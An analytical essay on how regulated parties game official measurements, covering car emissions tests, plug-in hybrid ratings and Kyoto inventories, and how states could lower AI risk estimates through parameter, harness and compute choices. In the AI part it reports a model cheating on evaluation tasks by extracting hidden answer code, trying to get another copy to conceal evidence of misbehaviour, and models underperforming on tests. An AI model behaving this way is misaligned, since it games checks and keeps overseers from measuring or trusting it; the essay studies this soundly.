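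They also considered whether people drive less carefully once fuel costs them less. If so, the gap should have been larger and faster-growing for diesel cars, which are about 30% more efficient than petrol cars, but it wasn't. The gap grew at all ten of the brands they compared, and the spread between models did not widen, which suggests a practice common to the whole industry. But the fuel records can't separate the effects of different methods, and some of the gap may come from real technology that happens to work best at the test speeds.

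The European Court of Auditors found that the average road emissions of new cars in Europe did not fall between 2009 and 2019, mainly because manufacturers focused on lowering emissions in laboratory tests rather than on the road.

### Why buyers could gain

Car buyers who trust a false rating pay more for fuel than they expect, but they might still benefit. To find out whether they do, Reynaert and Sallee simulated the European car market with and without a CO₂ standard.

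Without a standard, gaming hurts buyers who are fooled by the ratings. They choose cars that don't suit them as well as they think, and they pay more because the cars look more economical. Under a strict standard, a manufacturer that complies honestly has to sell more of its efficient models, which pushes buyers into cars they like less. A manufacturer that games the test avoids that cost, and buyers get part of the saving through lower prices. Under a wide range of assumptions, this benefit was about ten times as large as the harm from choosing the wrong car, so buyers gained on balance even when they were fooled.

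The calculation leaves out the climate damage, which falls on everyone. In the simulations, a standard also roughly tripled what a single manufacturer could gain by gaming the test while its rivals stayed honest. This puts pressure on honest manufacturers to game it too.

### Defeat devices and the Volkswagen case

A taped-up car does better in the test than an ordinary one, but its emission controls work as they would on the road. A defeat device makes those controls less effective outside the test. European and American law banned such devices, with some exceptions, for example to protect the engine.

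In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and both emitted many times the legal limit of NOx, although the models had passed in the laboratory. California's regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent more than a year asking why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but the regulators still found too much NOx when they retested the cars. Volkswagen admitted the truth only when the EPA was refusing to approve its models for the following year. The scandal became public in September 2015 (HNonline, *Kauza dieselgate*, 2026).

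Volkswagen installed software in millions of cars that detected emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. The software ran the emission controls fully during tests and reduced them in ordinary driving. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017, and a German court convicted four of its former managers of fraud in 2025.

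Volkswagen's confession made its intent clear, but other cases have been harder to settle. In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën, in litigation covering about 1.6 million claims. The claimants argued that a car's emissions should barely differ during and outside the test, but the judge required proof that the manufacturer meant the car to behave differently when it recognised the test, according to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England*. She found devices that met this standard in some Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën vehicles and none in the Ford, Renault or Nissan samples.

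The result depended heavily on that definition. The judge said that under a broader one, every lead manufacturer would have had a defeat device, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Alta corte rechaza la mayoría de las reclamaciones de dieselgate*. The claimants' lawyers say that she departed from settled EU case law, so software that is lawful in Britain may be illegal in the EU. The High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal in October, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). The judge also found the measurements hard to interpret, because no method of isolating the effect of one engine setting on NOx was fully satisfactory.

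### When high figures became useful

In 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicle Test Procedure (WLTP), which is closer to normal driving and closed many of the old loopholes. But the changeover gave manufacturers a new reason to want high WLTP figures. The European Commission had proposed targets for 2025 and 2030 as cuts of 15% and 30% from the 2020 level on the new test, so a higher 2020 level would make those targets easier to meet. Manufacturers still wanted low NEDC figures because they had to meet their 2020 target on the old test.

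Suppose a manufacturer's cars emit 120 g/km on the new test, and its limit is set 15% below that baseline, at 102 g/km. If the manufacturer declares a figure 4.5% too high, the baseline becomes 125.4 g/km and the limit rises to 106.6 g/km. The manufacturer can then meet the limit by cutting actual emissions by about 11%.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre found a difference of just that size. In 114 sets of WLTP data, declared values were on average 4.5% above the measured ones, according to *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* from the BVRLA, a British trade body for vehicle rental and leasing. *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (Müller, 2018) reported a difference of as much as 13% for some models. This was possible because type approval compares a value the manufacturer declares with one that testers measure under an authority's supervision,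 and the official figure need not be the measured one. The researchers also saw "some evidence" that manufacturers had set up their test cars to use more fuel on the WLTP and as little as possible on the NEDC.

The manufacturers denied this. Germany's car industry association, the VDA, said reporting higher emissions "would be counterproductive". It had a point, since a high rating can cost a buyer more in tax and put people off the car. Volkswagen said independent institutions carried out its tests under neutral supervision and ruled out any artificial increase. PSA, then the maker of Peugeot and Citroën, said there was "no cheating" and that it published all its emissions data.

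Caution probably doesn't explain why manufacturers declared values that were slightly too high. They could have innocently wanted a margin in case production cars turned out slightly worse than the prototype, but they would have wanted the same margin on the old test, where the incentive was reversed and declared values were typically about 4% below the measured ones. The evidence about how manufacturers set up the cars is weaker, because the Commission named no companies and presented it only as a suspicion.

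The EU's industry and climate commissioners described the problem in a letter to the other EU institutions. The campaign group Transport & Environment obtained the letter and reported on it in *European Commission finds evidence of car industry manipulating WLTP tests*. Officials suggested basing the later targets on measured values and making manufacturers use the same configuration for both tests. Either change would take a choice away from manufacturers, and nobody would have to prove why they had chosen as they did.

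### Road tests and national inspectors

New models now also have to pass a Real Driving Emissions test, in which portable instruments measure NOx and some other pollutants on public roads. Software finds it much harder to recognise a test in ordinary traffic than one on a dynamometer. The CO₂ rating still comes from the laboratory test.

Inspectors can also choose the car themselves. For its 2025 programme, Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency took 18 vehicles from hire fleets and dealers, so that manufacturers could not prepare them, and used laboratories that no carmaker owned. Primary Ignition's *DVSA tests 18 vehicles against Euro 6 and Euro 5* (2026) describes road tests of 1.5 to 2 hours in urban, rural and motorway traffic. The agency raised no concerns about the six models named in the article. The sample was small, but a manufacturer can't know which of its cars an inspector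 will choose.

Even road test results are adjusted for temperature. Below 3°C, the rules treat conditions as "extended" and testers divide the result by 1.6, so a car that emits 120 mg/km counts as emitting 75. The British agency also published results without this adjustment.

In the EU, inspection still depends mainly on national authorities. A 2018 law gave the Commission more power to oversee them and required more checks on cars in production and on the road. Each authority must now make sure that manufacturers test enough newly built cars, and must attend at least one test per manufacturer every three years. The Court of Auditors visited three member states and found that the authorities in two had not carried out the required checks on manufacturers. The Commission had only limited information about those checks, so it could not easily tell when they were missed.

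A national authority has little to gain from being strict. Strict checks cost a domestic employer money, and the manufacturer can take its next model to an authority in another country. An authority could also neglect its checks because it is understaffed, without meaning to protect anyone.

Legislators also wrote concessions into the CO₂ rules, much as Kyoto's negotiators did with forests. In 2020, for example, a manufacturer could exclude the 5% of its cars with the highest emissions from its average. The Court of Auditors found that such provisions helped manufacturers meet their targets but had an adverse effect on emissions.

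### On-board fuel meters

The most useful reform may be the meter that records fuel use in new cars registered since 2021. With its readings, the EU no longer has to rely on fuel-card records from one country. Manufacturers collect the readings remotely or when a car comes in for service, and since May 2023 governments have also had to collect them at roadworthiness inspections.

The European Commission published the first results in its *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024). Petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted 23.7% more CO₂ on the road than in the official test, and diesel cars 18.1% more. The Commission estimates that the gap under the old test had reached around 40% by 2017, so the new test roughly halved it.

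Those figures come from only 7.2% of the cars registered that year. Ford's German company and Mercedes-Benz supplied 43% of the usable data, and most manufacturers reported fewer than 5% of their cars. The petrol and diesel cars in the sample were also heavier than average, and heavy cars tend to have larger gaps. Coverage is now much better. *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, a study by the Joint Research Centre, uses readings from 7.7 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023.

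A gap of this size does not by itself show gaming, because no laboratory test can reproduce every hill, traffic jam and cold morning. The Commission had expected a gap of about 16%. The ICCT compared meter data for about 8 million cars registered from 2021 to 2023 and found an average gap of around 20% for combustion cars, as New Energy World reports. A growing gap would be more suspicious. An earlier ICCT study found that the gap for cars registered in Germany rose from 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. The two studies found different levels because they used different data, but the German trend suggests that the new test may be losing accuracy as the old one did.

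If the gap does grow, the Commission could change the test, correct the official figures or set targets for road emissions directly.

### The electric share of plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains, and an engine that takes over when the battery is low. Its CO₂ rating therefore depends on how much of the distance people drive on electricity. No laboratory can measure that, so the rules supply a value called the utility factor:

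official CO₂ = electric share × emissions in electric mode + (1 − electric share) × emissions in engine mode.

A hybrid might emit nothing in electric mode and 150 g/km with the engine running. If the rules assume it covers 80% of its distance in electric mode, its official figure is 30 g/km. If they assume 30%, the figure is 105 g/km.

The factor also affects how much a manufacturer's other cars can emit within its target. If the manufacturer sells four petrol cars at 150 g for each hybrid, its average is 126 g with the hybrid at 30 g and 141 g with the hybrid at 105 g. From 2020 to 2022, the EU also counted any car with an official figure below 50 g as more than one car, so an optimistic factor could give this hybrid extra weight in the average.

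Transport & Environment analysed meter readings from plug-in hybrids registered between 2021 and 2023 and found that drivers covered 27% of their distance on electricity, while the official figures assumed 84%. On the simplified formula above, that error alone would make road emissions 0.73 / 0.16, or about 4.6, times the official level. The actual ratio for 2023 was 4.9, according to the Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds*, so this one wrong parameter can account for nearly all of the gap.

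The gap has also widened. The 2021 figures in the table come from the Commission, and the later ones come from Transport & Environment's analysis of official data, which The Next Web reported in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*.

| Year of registration | Official, g CO₂/km | On the road, g CO₂/km | Road divided by official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 39.6 | 139.4 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 28 | 138 | 4.9 |
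| 2024 | 24 | 145 | 6.0 |

Official emissions fell without a matching fall in emissions on the road. They fell because batteries got larger and the rules assume that people whose cars have a longer electric range drive further on electricity.

The ICCT estimates that the official figures for plug-in hybrids registered from 2021 to 2025 miss about 100 million tonnes of CO₂. *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (electrive, 2026) gives this as 20 million tonnes a year, but that is the lifetime total for each year's 840,000 new cars, at 99 g/km over 240,000 km per car. Much of the 100 million tonnes has therefore not been emitted yet.

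The EU decided in 2023 to lower the assumed electric share in two steps. The first came in 2025, so none of the cars in the table reflect it. The second was due to begin on 29 November 2026. In *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*, Källenius and Zink (2026) wrote to the Commission's president to oppose the second step on behalf of Europe's carmakers and parts suppliers, with the support of 18 national associations. They argued that a further cut would devalue investments worth billions of euros when the industry was already losing jobs. They also pointed out that the electric share ranges from about 15% in Romania to almost 50% in Scandinavia, and is highest where public chargers are common and cheap. In their view, governments should improve charging instead of penalising the technology.

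Because countries vary, any single factor will be wrong for some of them. But that doesn't justify keeping a high one, since an official CO₂ figure is supposed to describe what cars emit with the chargers that exist. Källenius and Zink also expect longer ranges to raise the electric share. That may happen, although average road emissions rose between 2023 and 2024 while ranges were increasing.

The Commission was already planning to defer the tighter calculation in December 2025, according to Energy Connects' *EU Mulls Five-Year Respite From Combustion Ban for Hybrids*. In November 2026 it proposed to postpone the second step until 1 January 2030 for hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km, and to update the factor regularly from road data after that. The delay would apply retroactively from 29 November, but the European Parliament and the member states can still object, according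 to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*. The VDA welcomed the proposal but complained that the postponement would end too soon, at the end of 2029, as ecomento's *Neue Emissionsberechnung für Plug-in-Hybride soll erst 2030 kommen* (2026) reports. Transport & Environment wanted the correction to go ahead.

The Commission's draft acknowledges a "significant difference" between official and road emissions for these cars. The regulator would therefore be granting the delay knowingly, much as Kyoto's negotiators openly granted forest caps to Japan and Russia. The delay would still leave manufacturers with official figures that overstate their progress. The average plug-in hybrid sold in the EU in 2024 had an electric range of 78.4 km, so many manufacturers could meet the 80 km condition by fitting a slightly larger battery, even if their customers never charge it.

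## How could a state lower its AI risk estimate while following the method?

An AI risk estimate would need many more parameters than a plug-in hybrid's CO₂ rating, and nobody would have anything like fuel records to check them against. The risk models published so far show that many of these parameters would be based on judgement.

### Measured and judged values in a published risk model

One of the first detailed attempts comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

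expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The team estimated each factor twice, first for attackers who get no useful help from AI and then for attackers with unrestricted access to a model of a given ability. Uplift is the ratio of the second estimate to the first. If AI doubles an attacker's chance of success, the uplift on that factor is 2.

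The measured part consists mainly of test scores and some records of past attacks. The scores come from two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), one of 40 hacking puzzles and the other of 40 real software flaws. Estimating the uplift from a score takes judgement, because no data connect the two. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the general method, explains that there is too little data on harm from AI to test such models. The SaferAI team therefore asks experts, as the nuclear industry does when it lacks accident records.

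For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached supplied the uplift values. For the other eight kinds of attack, the team had a language model play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Both panels estimated the small-company case, and the humans put the increase in total risk much higher, in places more than ten times higher. If a common method accepted either kind of panel, a state could choose the one that gave the lower figure.

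The humans' estimates were also so skewed that the mean was higher than at least three quarters of them. A state could get a lower figure from the same answers by reporting the median instead of the mean.

Even the estimates for a world without AI depend on a chain of assumptions. To count the groups behind the small-company attacks, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminal affiliates who carry out ransomware attacks. They assume that about a third, or 200 in round numbers, are skilled teams of around ten people. They then assume that 40% of those teams go after small companies, 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of what is left break in through a software flaw:

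200 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.29 ≈ 10 groups.

With other shares that the team considers plausible, the number of groups ranges from 1 to 40. Attempts per group range from 75 to 500 a year, with 200 most likely. The central values give 2,000 attempts a year, while an official who used the low end of both ranges would report 75. Both numbers are unlikely to be that low at once, but each has a published justification.

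A state could also lower its estimate through its choice of data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared way for companies to set limits on dangerous capabilities, based on expected harm. It uses an estimate of $500 billion for the world's yearly losses from cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's complaints centre recorded only $16.6 billion in 2024. If AI adds 1% to the losses, the added harm is $5 billion a year using the first figure and $166 million using the second. With a limit of $1 billion a year, switching to the FBI figure would bring the estimate under the limit. The paper warns that a threshold based only on reported losses would substantially understate the harm, but a state could still defend the FBI figure as the one that rests on actual complaints.

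Both teams acknowledge that their numbers are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues call their parameter values illustrative, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. But a treaty that set a tolerable level of risk would require decisions based on figures like these.

### An invented example

A smaller formula makes it easier to see how these choices combine. Suppose that states have agreed to estimate how much AI adds to the yearly risk of a catastrophic biological attack:

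added yearly risk = attempts × baseline success × (uplift − 1) × share passing safeguards × share of systems counted.

Baseline success is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI. The formula subtracts 1 from the uplift because only the increase is due to AI. The share passing safeguards is the proportion of attackers who get the help they want despite the developer's protections. Every value below is invented except the two uplift figures, which come from a real trial described in the next part. The tolerable level of 1% a year is also invented.

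| Value | Cautious choice | Convenient choice | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 20 | None |
| Baseline success | 0.5% | 0.5% | None |
| Uplift | 2.6 | 1.4 | Divides it by 4 |
| Share passing safeguards | 0.5 | 0.2 | Divides it by 2.5 |
| Share of systems counted | 1 | 0.6 | Divides it by 1.7 |
| **Added yearly risk** | **8%** | **0.48%** | **Divides it by about 17** |

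The two calculations are:

20 × 0.005 × 1.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.08, or 8%

20 × 0.005 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0048, or 0.48%.

The state has gone from eight times the tolerable level to less than half of it, with the same models, the same safeguards and the same potential attackers. (Strictly, the formula gives the expected number of extra successful attacks a year, which is close to a probability when the number is small.)

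No single change would have brought the estimate under the limit. Starting from 8%, the lower uplift alone reduces it to 2%, the lower safeguards value to 3.2% and the narrower boundary to 4.8%. The uplift and safeguards values together reduce it to 0.8%, which is already under the limit. A reviewer who examined each value separately might find all of them reasonable and miss that every choice lowered the estimate.

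The formula is most sensitive to uplift when uplift is small. If experts lower their uplift estimate from 1.4 to 1.2, the result halves, yet few of them would argue over that difference.

The effect of safeguards is probably the easiest value to adjust. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their cyber models because determined attackers can still get round the protections on most systems, but they note that another multiplier could represent them. Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest on how much harm different release conditions prevent. Unless the rules supplied a conservative default, each state would have to choose its own value, and it could truthfully say that nobody had measured the right one.

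### The trial behind the uplift values

The uplift values of 1.4 and 2.6 come from the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use.

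Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their preregistered main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

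Only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps of most tasks.

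In the invented example, the cautious state used the top of that interval and the other state used the central estimate. The central estimate is the better single guess, so a state could use it without meaning to mislead. But these numbers only illustrate how wide the span is. They come from a trial of students doing laboratory tasks, and a real attack's chance of success also depends on many things the trial did not test.

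Several other values from the same trial could go into the formula. The ratio between the two groups for the main result is 0.79, which would make the added risk negative. With the cautious values for everything else, AI would appear to reduce the yearly risk by about one percentage point. The pooled model's estimate for the three core tasks combined is 1.32. Applying 1.42 to each of the three tasks and multiplying would give about 2.9. A method would have to specify which of these figures to use and where in the calculation it belongs.

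A common method would also have to prevent states from counting safeguards twice. The models in the trial had their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off, so reducing the result afterwards to account for safeguards is legitimate. If another state ran a trial with the filters on and then applied the same reduction, it would count their protection twice. With a safeguards value of 0.2, this would make the risk estimate up to five times too low.

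The trial tested models from mid-2025. Because the evidence is published and of good quality, a state could also keep using the trial's figures to estimate the risk from their much more capable successors.

### How much test settings can change an input

Three recent sets of results show how much a test score can change when the tester makes a different, defensible choice, even though inputs look more reliable than parameters because they come from tests.

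In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to find its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The result depended on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

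| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. A state could use that figure to report that a new model had added nothing to its risk. Treating cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model can do the work it was given, but less so when testing whether it could help someone break into a computer, since finding a hole in the test environment takes some of the same skills. The highest figure is probably misleading too, because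 METR concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. It doesn't measure danger, but it has been run on one model under clearly labelled conditions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness (the program that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher score cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

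Within the Standard harness, Astra's score also varied with the reasoning effort testers selected. It was 62.7% at the maximum setting, 17.5% at the low setting, and 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none. A tester who chose the low setting would therefore have obtained the lowest score without choosing the nominally weakest setting.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it tests every developer's model under the same conditions. A state could give the same reason for using a plain harness in its risk estimate. This would make the comparison between models fair, but an attacker could use a better harness, and the risk depends on what the model can do with the best one available.

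Developers usually want the higher score. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argued for a harness that retains reasoning and condenses conversations, after GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly with the official one. Under a common risk methodology, the same company and its government would have a reason to prefer the official harness, because a lower score would mean a lower risk estimate. Comparing results from different harnesses also gives a false picture of progress. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. A state could make its risk appear to fall by using a strong harness in the first year and a plain one in the next.

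The amount of computing that testers allow has a similar effect. UK AISI limits each attempt at a cyber task to a certain number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability*, it reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. (This horizon is for tasks the model completes 80% of the time, so it isn't comparable with METR's figures for Sol.) One simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

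If the experts in the invented example read a 2-hour horizon as an uplift of 1.4 and a 14-hour horizon as 2.6, the token limit alone would change the estimated risk fourfold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a similar example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it over a threshold. In the study's actual results, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

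*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares seven benchmarks and reports that computing beyond the usual budgets raised scores substantially on cyber tasks and hard mathematics, but much less on a health benchmark and two software benchmarks. A low computing budget would therefore distort a cyber estimate more than a health one. Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks in the paper's main set.

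Cost only partly justifies a low token budget. At 50 million tokens, an average run in AISI's study cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. A full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each, so the total could strain a small testing body, but it would hardly strain the government of a country that builds frontier models.

AISI has a better reason for its own limit of 2.5 million tokens. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it explains that the limit keeps results comparable over time, and that without it the newest models succeed too often for their horizons to be calculated. It acknowledges that the limit understates what these models can do. A fixed token budget in a common method would also make the figures comparable, but might make all of them too low.

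A state could also lower its estimate by testing an early version of a model and reporting the accurate but outdated result under the model's name. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and AISI found that it could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". A later version with the same name completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, but the first success on "Cooling Tower" is harder to dismiss.

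Officials could repeat a test and submit only the lowest score. Suppose a model's true success rate is 45% and the rules require ten attempts. A single batch of ten has about a 27% chance of producing three successes or fewer. If the state runs four batches and submits the lowest, that chance rises to about 71%. This would be gaming rather than breaking the rules, unless the rules required the state to report every run.

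A model may also perform below its real ability on a test, which would lower the input to the estimate even if no official chose a favourable setting.

### What a state could leave out

A state that believes its risk is high can still report a low figure if the rules let it leave systems out. Doing so lowers the last value in the invented formula, the share of systems counted, which unlike the other values is not an estimate of how dangerous anything is.

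A simple count of systems may also hide how much risk an estimate omits. Suppose a state has ten systems and leaves out four. The formula uses a share of 0.6 for the systems included, whichever four are missing. If the missing systems are minor, the estimate omits almost no risk, but if they are the most capable and account for 70% of the risk, it covers only 30%.

**Internal use.** Developers use their own models before releasing them, and may never release some. A method that counted only released models would leave these out. Anterola and colleagues adjust harm for the conditions of release. A model that anyone can reach through a developer's online service has a weight of 1, and one with restricted access has a lower weight. A low weight for an unreleased model is reasonable where the danger is misuse by the public, who can't access it, but less so where the danger is that operators lose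 control. METR's report on Sol mentions incidents that OpenAI found by monitoring its own internal use of the model, including attempts to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A method that covered only use after release would exclude the internal use in which those incidents occurred.

A state could exempt its military systems from the estimate. Other states might accept this because they want the same exemption. They then couldn't tell whether a reported figure covered 90% of the risk or 30%, since estimating the missing share would reveal something about the secret systems. The government could also widen the exemption by moving a civilian model into a military programme after finding that it had dangerous abilities. The national estimate would then fall just as the risk became clearer.

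A developer could keep a model out of the estimate by training it with less compute than the threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, for example, the developer could train with 10²⁴ and recover some of the lost performance by having users pay for more compute when they run the model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much compute during use. This substitution has limits, because performance stops rising after a certain number of tokens, and larger models gain more from each token on long, difficult tasks. A compute threshold would therefore still catch the strongest models, at least for a time.

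**Open weights run abroad.** Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run a copy. Suppose a company in one country publishes a model and 90% of its use takes place in another. If the first country counts only use on its own territory, it reports 10%. If the second counts only models built by its own companies, it reports none, so neither country reports the remaining 90%. Emissions from wood fuel could go uncounted under the Kyoto Protocol in a similar way.

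Open weights also affect the safeguards value, which Anterola and colleagues allow to exceed 1 for such models because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its protections. If a state took the 0.2 in the invented example from a well-guarded online service and applied it to an open model, it would understate that model's contribution about fivefold.

A state could also leave out whole kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues narrowed their ransomware case to one way of breaking into small companies, which reduced 700 affiliates to about 10 groups. They did this to make the estimate more accurate, and they warn that their nine cases do not add up to the total cyber risk. In a national report, readers could easily mistake a narrow case for the whole. The omission would be larger in biology, where Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any numerical limit. If a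 method counted only risks that a state could quantify, it would count biological risk as zero. If states could choose which kinds of risk to include, as they could with Kyoto's optional land-use activities, each would have a reason to leave out those likely to push it over the limit.

### Where the comparison with Kyoto and cars fails

A government that sets the uplift at 1.4 doesn't secretly know the true value. Much of the uncertainty in AI risk is real, so the government may believe its low figure and have good scientists who agree. A carmaker that taped over the seams of a test car, by contrast, knew that customers would drive without the tape and could measure the car's emissions on the road.

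The same evidence can support different estimates. In the biology trial, 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of people without it finished the core tasks. A careful official could conclude that the models of the time gave novices little help. Another could prefer 2.6, citing the upper end of the interval and how much models have improved since. The nine experts in SaferAI's study had the same information and met to discuss it, yet their estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers still varied widely, and they varied more as the tasks became harder.

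Kyoto is a closer parallel, because forest projections were also forecasts, and Germany's scientists made theirs in good faith. But new surveys eventually showed how much carbon the forests had absorbed. Experience would correct an AI estimate much more slowly. In the invented example, attackers succeed on average once every ten years even without AI, since 20 × 0.5% is 10% a year. The cautious values raise the total to 18%, while the lower uplift and safeguards values, with every system counted, raise it to 10.8%. The probability of a decade without an attack would be about 17% under the cautious estimate and 34% under the lower one. Such a decade would favour the lower estimate by only two to one, and by then developers would have replaced the models many times.

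Because experts sincerely disagree about the risk, a government can also influence the result without asking anyone to lie. It can seek out experts who already think the risk is low and appoint them to the panel. Each would give an honest estimate, and the files would contain no instruction to change a number.

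## How can reviewers tell gaming from honest disagreement?

Documents alone will rarely prove gaming, so reviewers in other fields have looked for patterns that honest error is unlikely to produce. These tests raise false alarms, and some need data that AI risk estimates can't supply.

### Comparing a state with its peers and with outside estimates

In 2021 The Washington Post collected the greenhouse gas reports that 196 countries had sent to the United Nations. Its reporters used a statistical model to extend old reports to 2019, then compared the total with independent scientific estimates. The countries' total was 8.5 to 13.3 billion tonnes a year lower. The upper figure is 23% of humanity's total contribution to warming.

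A cruder comparison would have given a larger gap of about 16 billion tonnes, between the highest outside estimate (57.4 billion) and the total of the latest country reports (41.3 billion). But many of the reports were years out of date, some of the UN's data were wrong, and no country takes responsibility for international flights and shipping. One entry listed the land of the Central African Republic as absorbing 1.8 billion tonnes in 2010, enough to offset Russia's emissions. That is probably a mistake, because someone who wanted to mislead would choose a more believable number.

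Malaysia's report for 2016 is harder to explain away. It claimed that the country's forests had absorbed more than 243 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide, which removed 73% of its emissions from the total. The forests cover about 68,000 square miles, or 17.6 million hectares, so each hectare would have absorbed:

243 / 17.6 = 13.8 tonnes a year.

That is about four times the rate for similar forests in Indonesia. UN reviewers called it an "unusually large figure" and could not reproduce it using any of three separate methods. Several scientists told the Post that it would make sense only if all of Malaysia's forests were growing like young saplings.

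Other entries had errors in the same direction. Malaysia reported that it converted no land to crops in 2016, but satellite data showed a net gain of about 166,000 hectares of oil palm, some of which may have replaced other crops. Malaysia also reported 29 Mt of emissions from drained peat under cropland, while a German peat specialist calculated 111 Mt. Several errors that all favour the reporting country are stronger evidence of gaming than one outlier, although out-of-date methods can produce the same pattern.

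Malaysia rejected the criticism. Zaini Ujang, the senior official at its environment ministry, told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that UN experts had reviewed the report and considered it exemplary. He said they could reproduce the forest figures, and had found this difficult only because the national forest inventory was in Malay. He also said most of the country's peatland had been converted in the 1950s and 1960s, so it now emits less than newly drained land.

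A reviewer could check the point about language by having the inventory translated and repeating the calculation. How long ago the land was drained might explain part of the difference over peat. Neither point explains why Malaysian trees would absorb carbon four times as fast as Indonesian ones.

Faizal Parish, who runs a Malaysian environmental organisation, suggested more ordinary causes. The ministry had used emission factors from 2006 guidelines and had agreed to update them in its next report. It also relied on land-use data from Malaysia's state governments, which showed no conversion to farmland for 10 to 20 years. Those governments earn money from logging, so their data could already have been too favourable when national officials received it. A national AI estimate would have the same weakness if it relied on developers' own test results.

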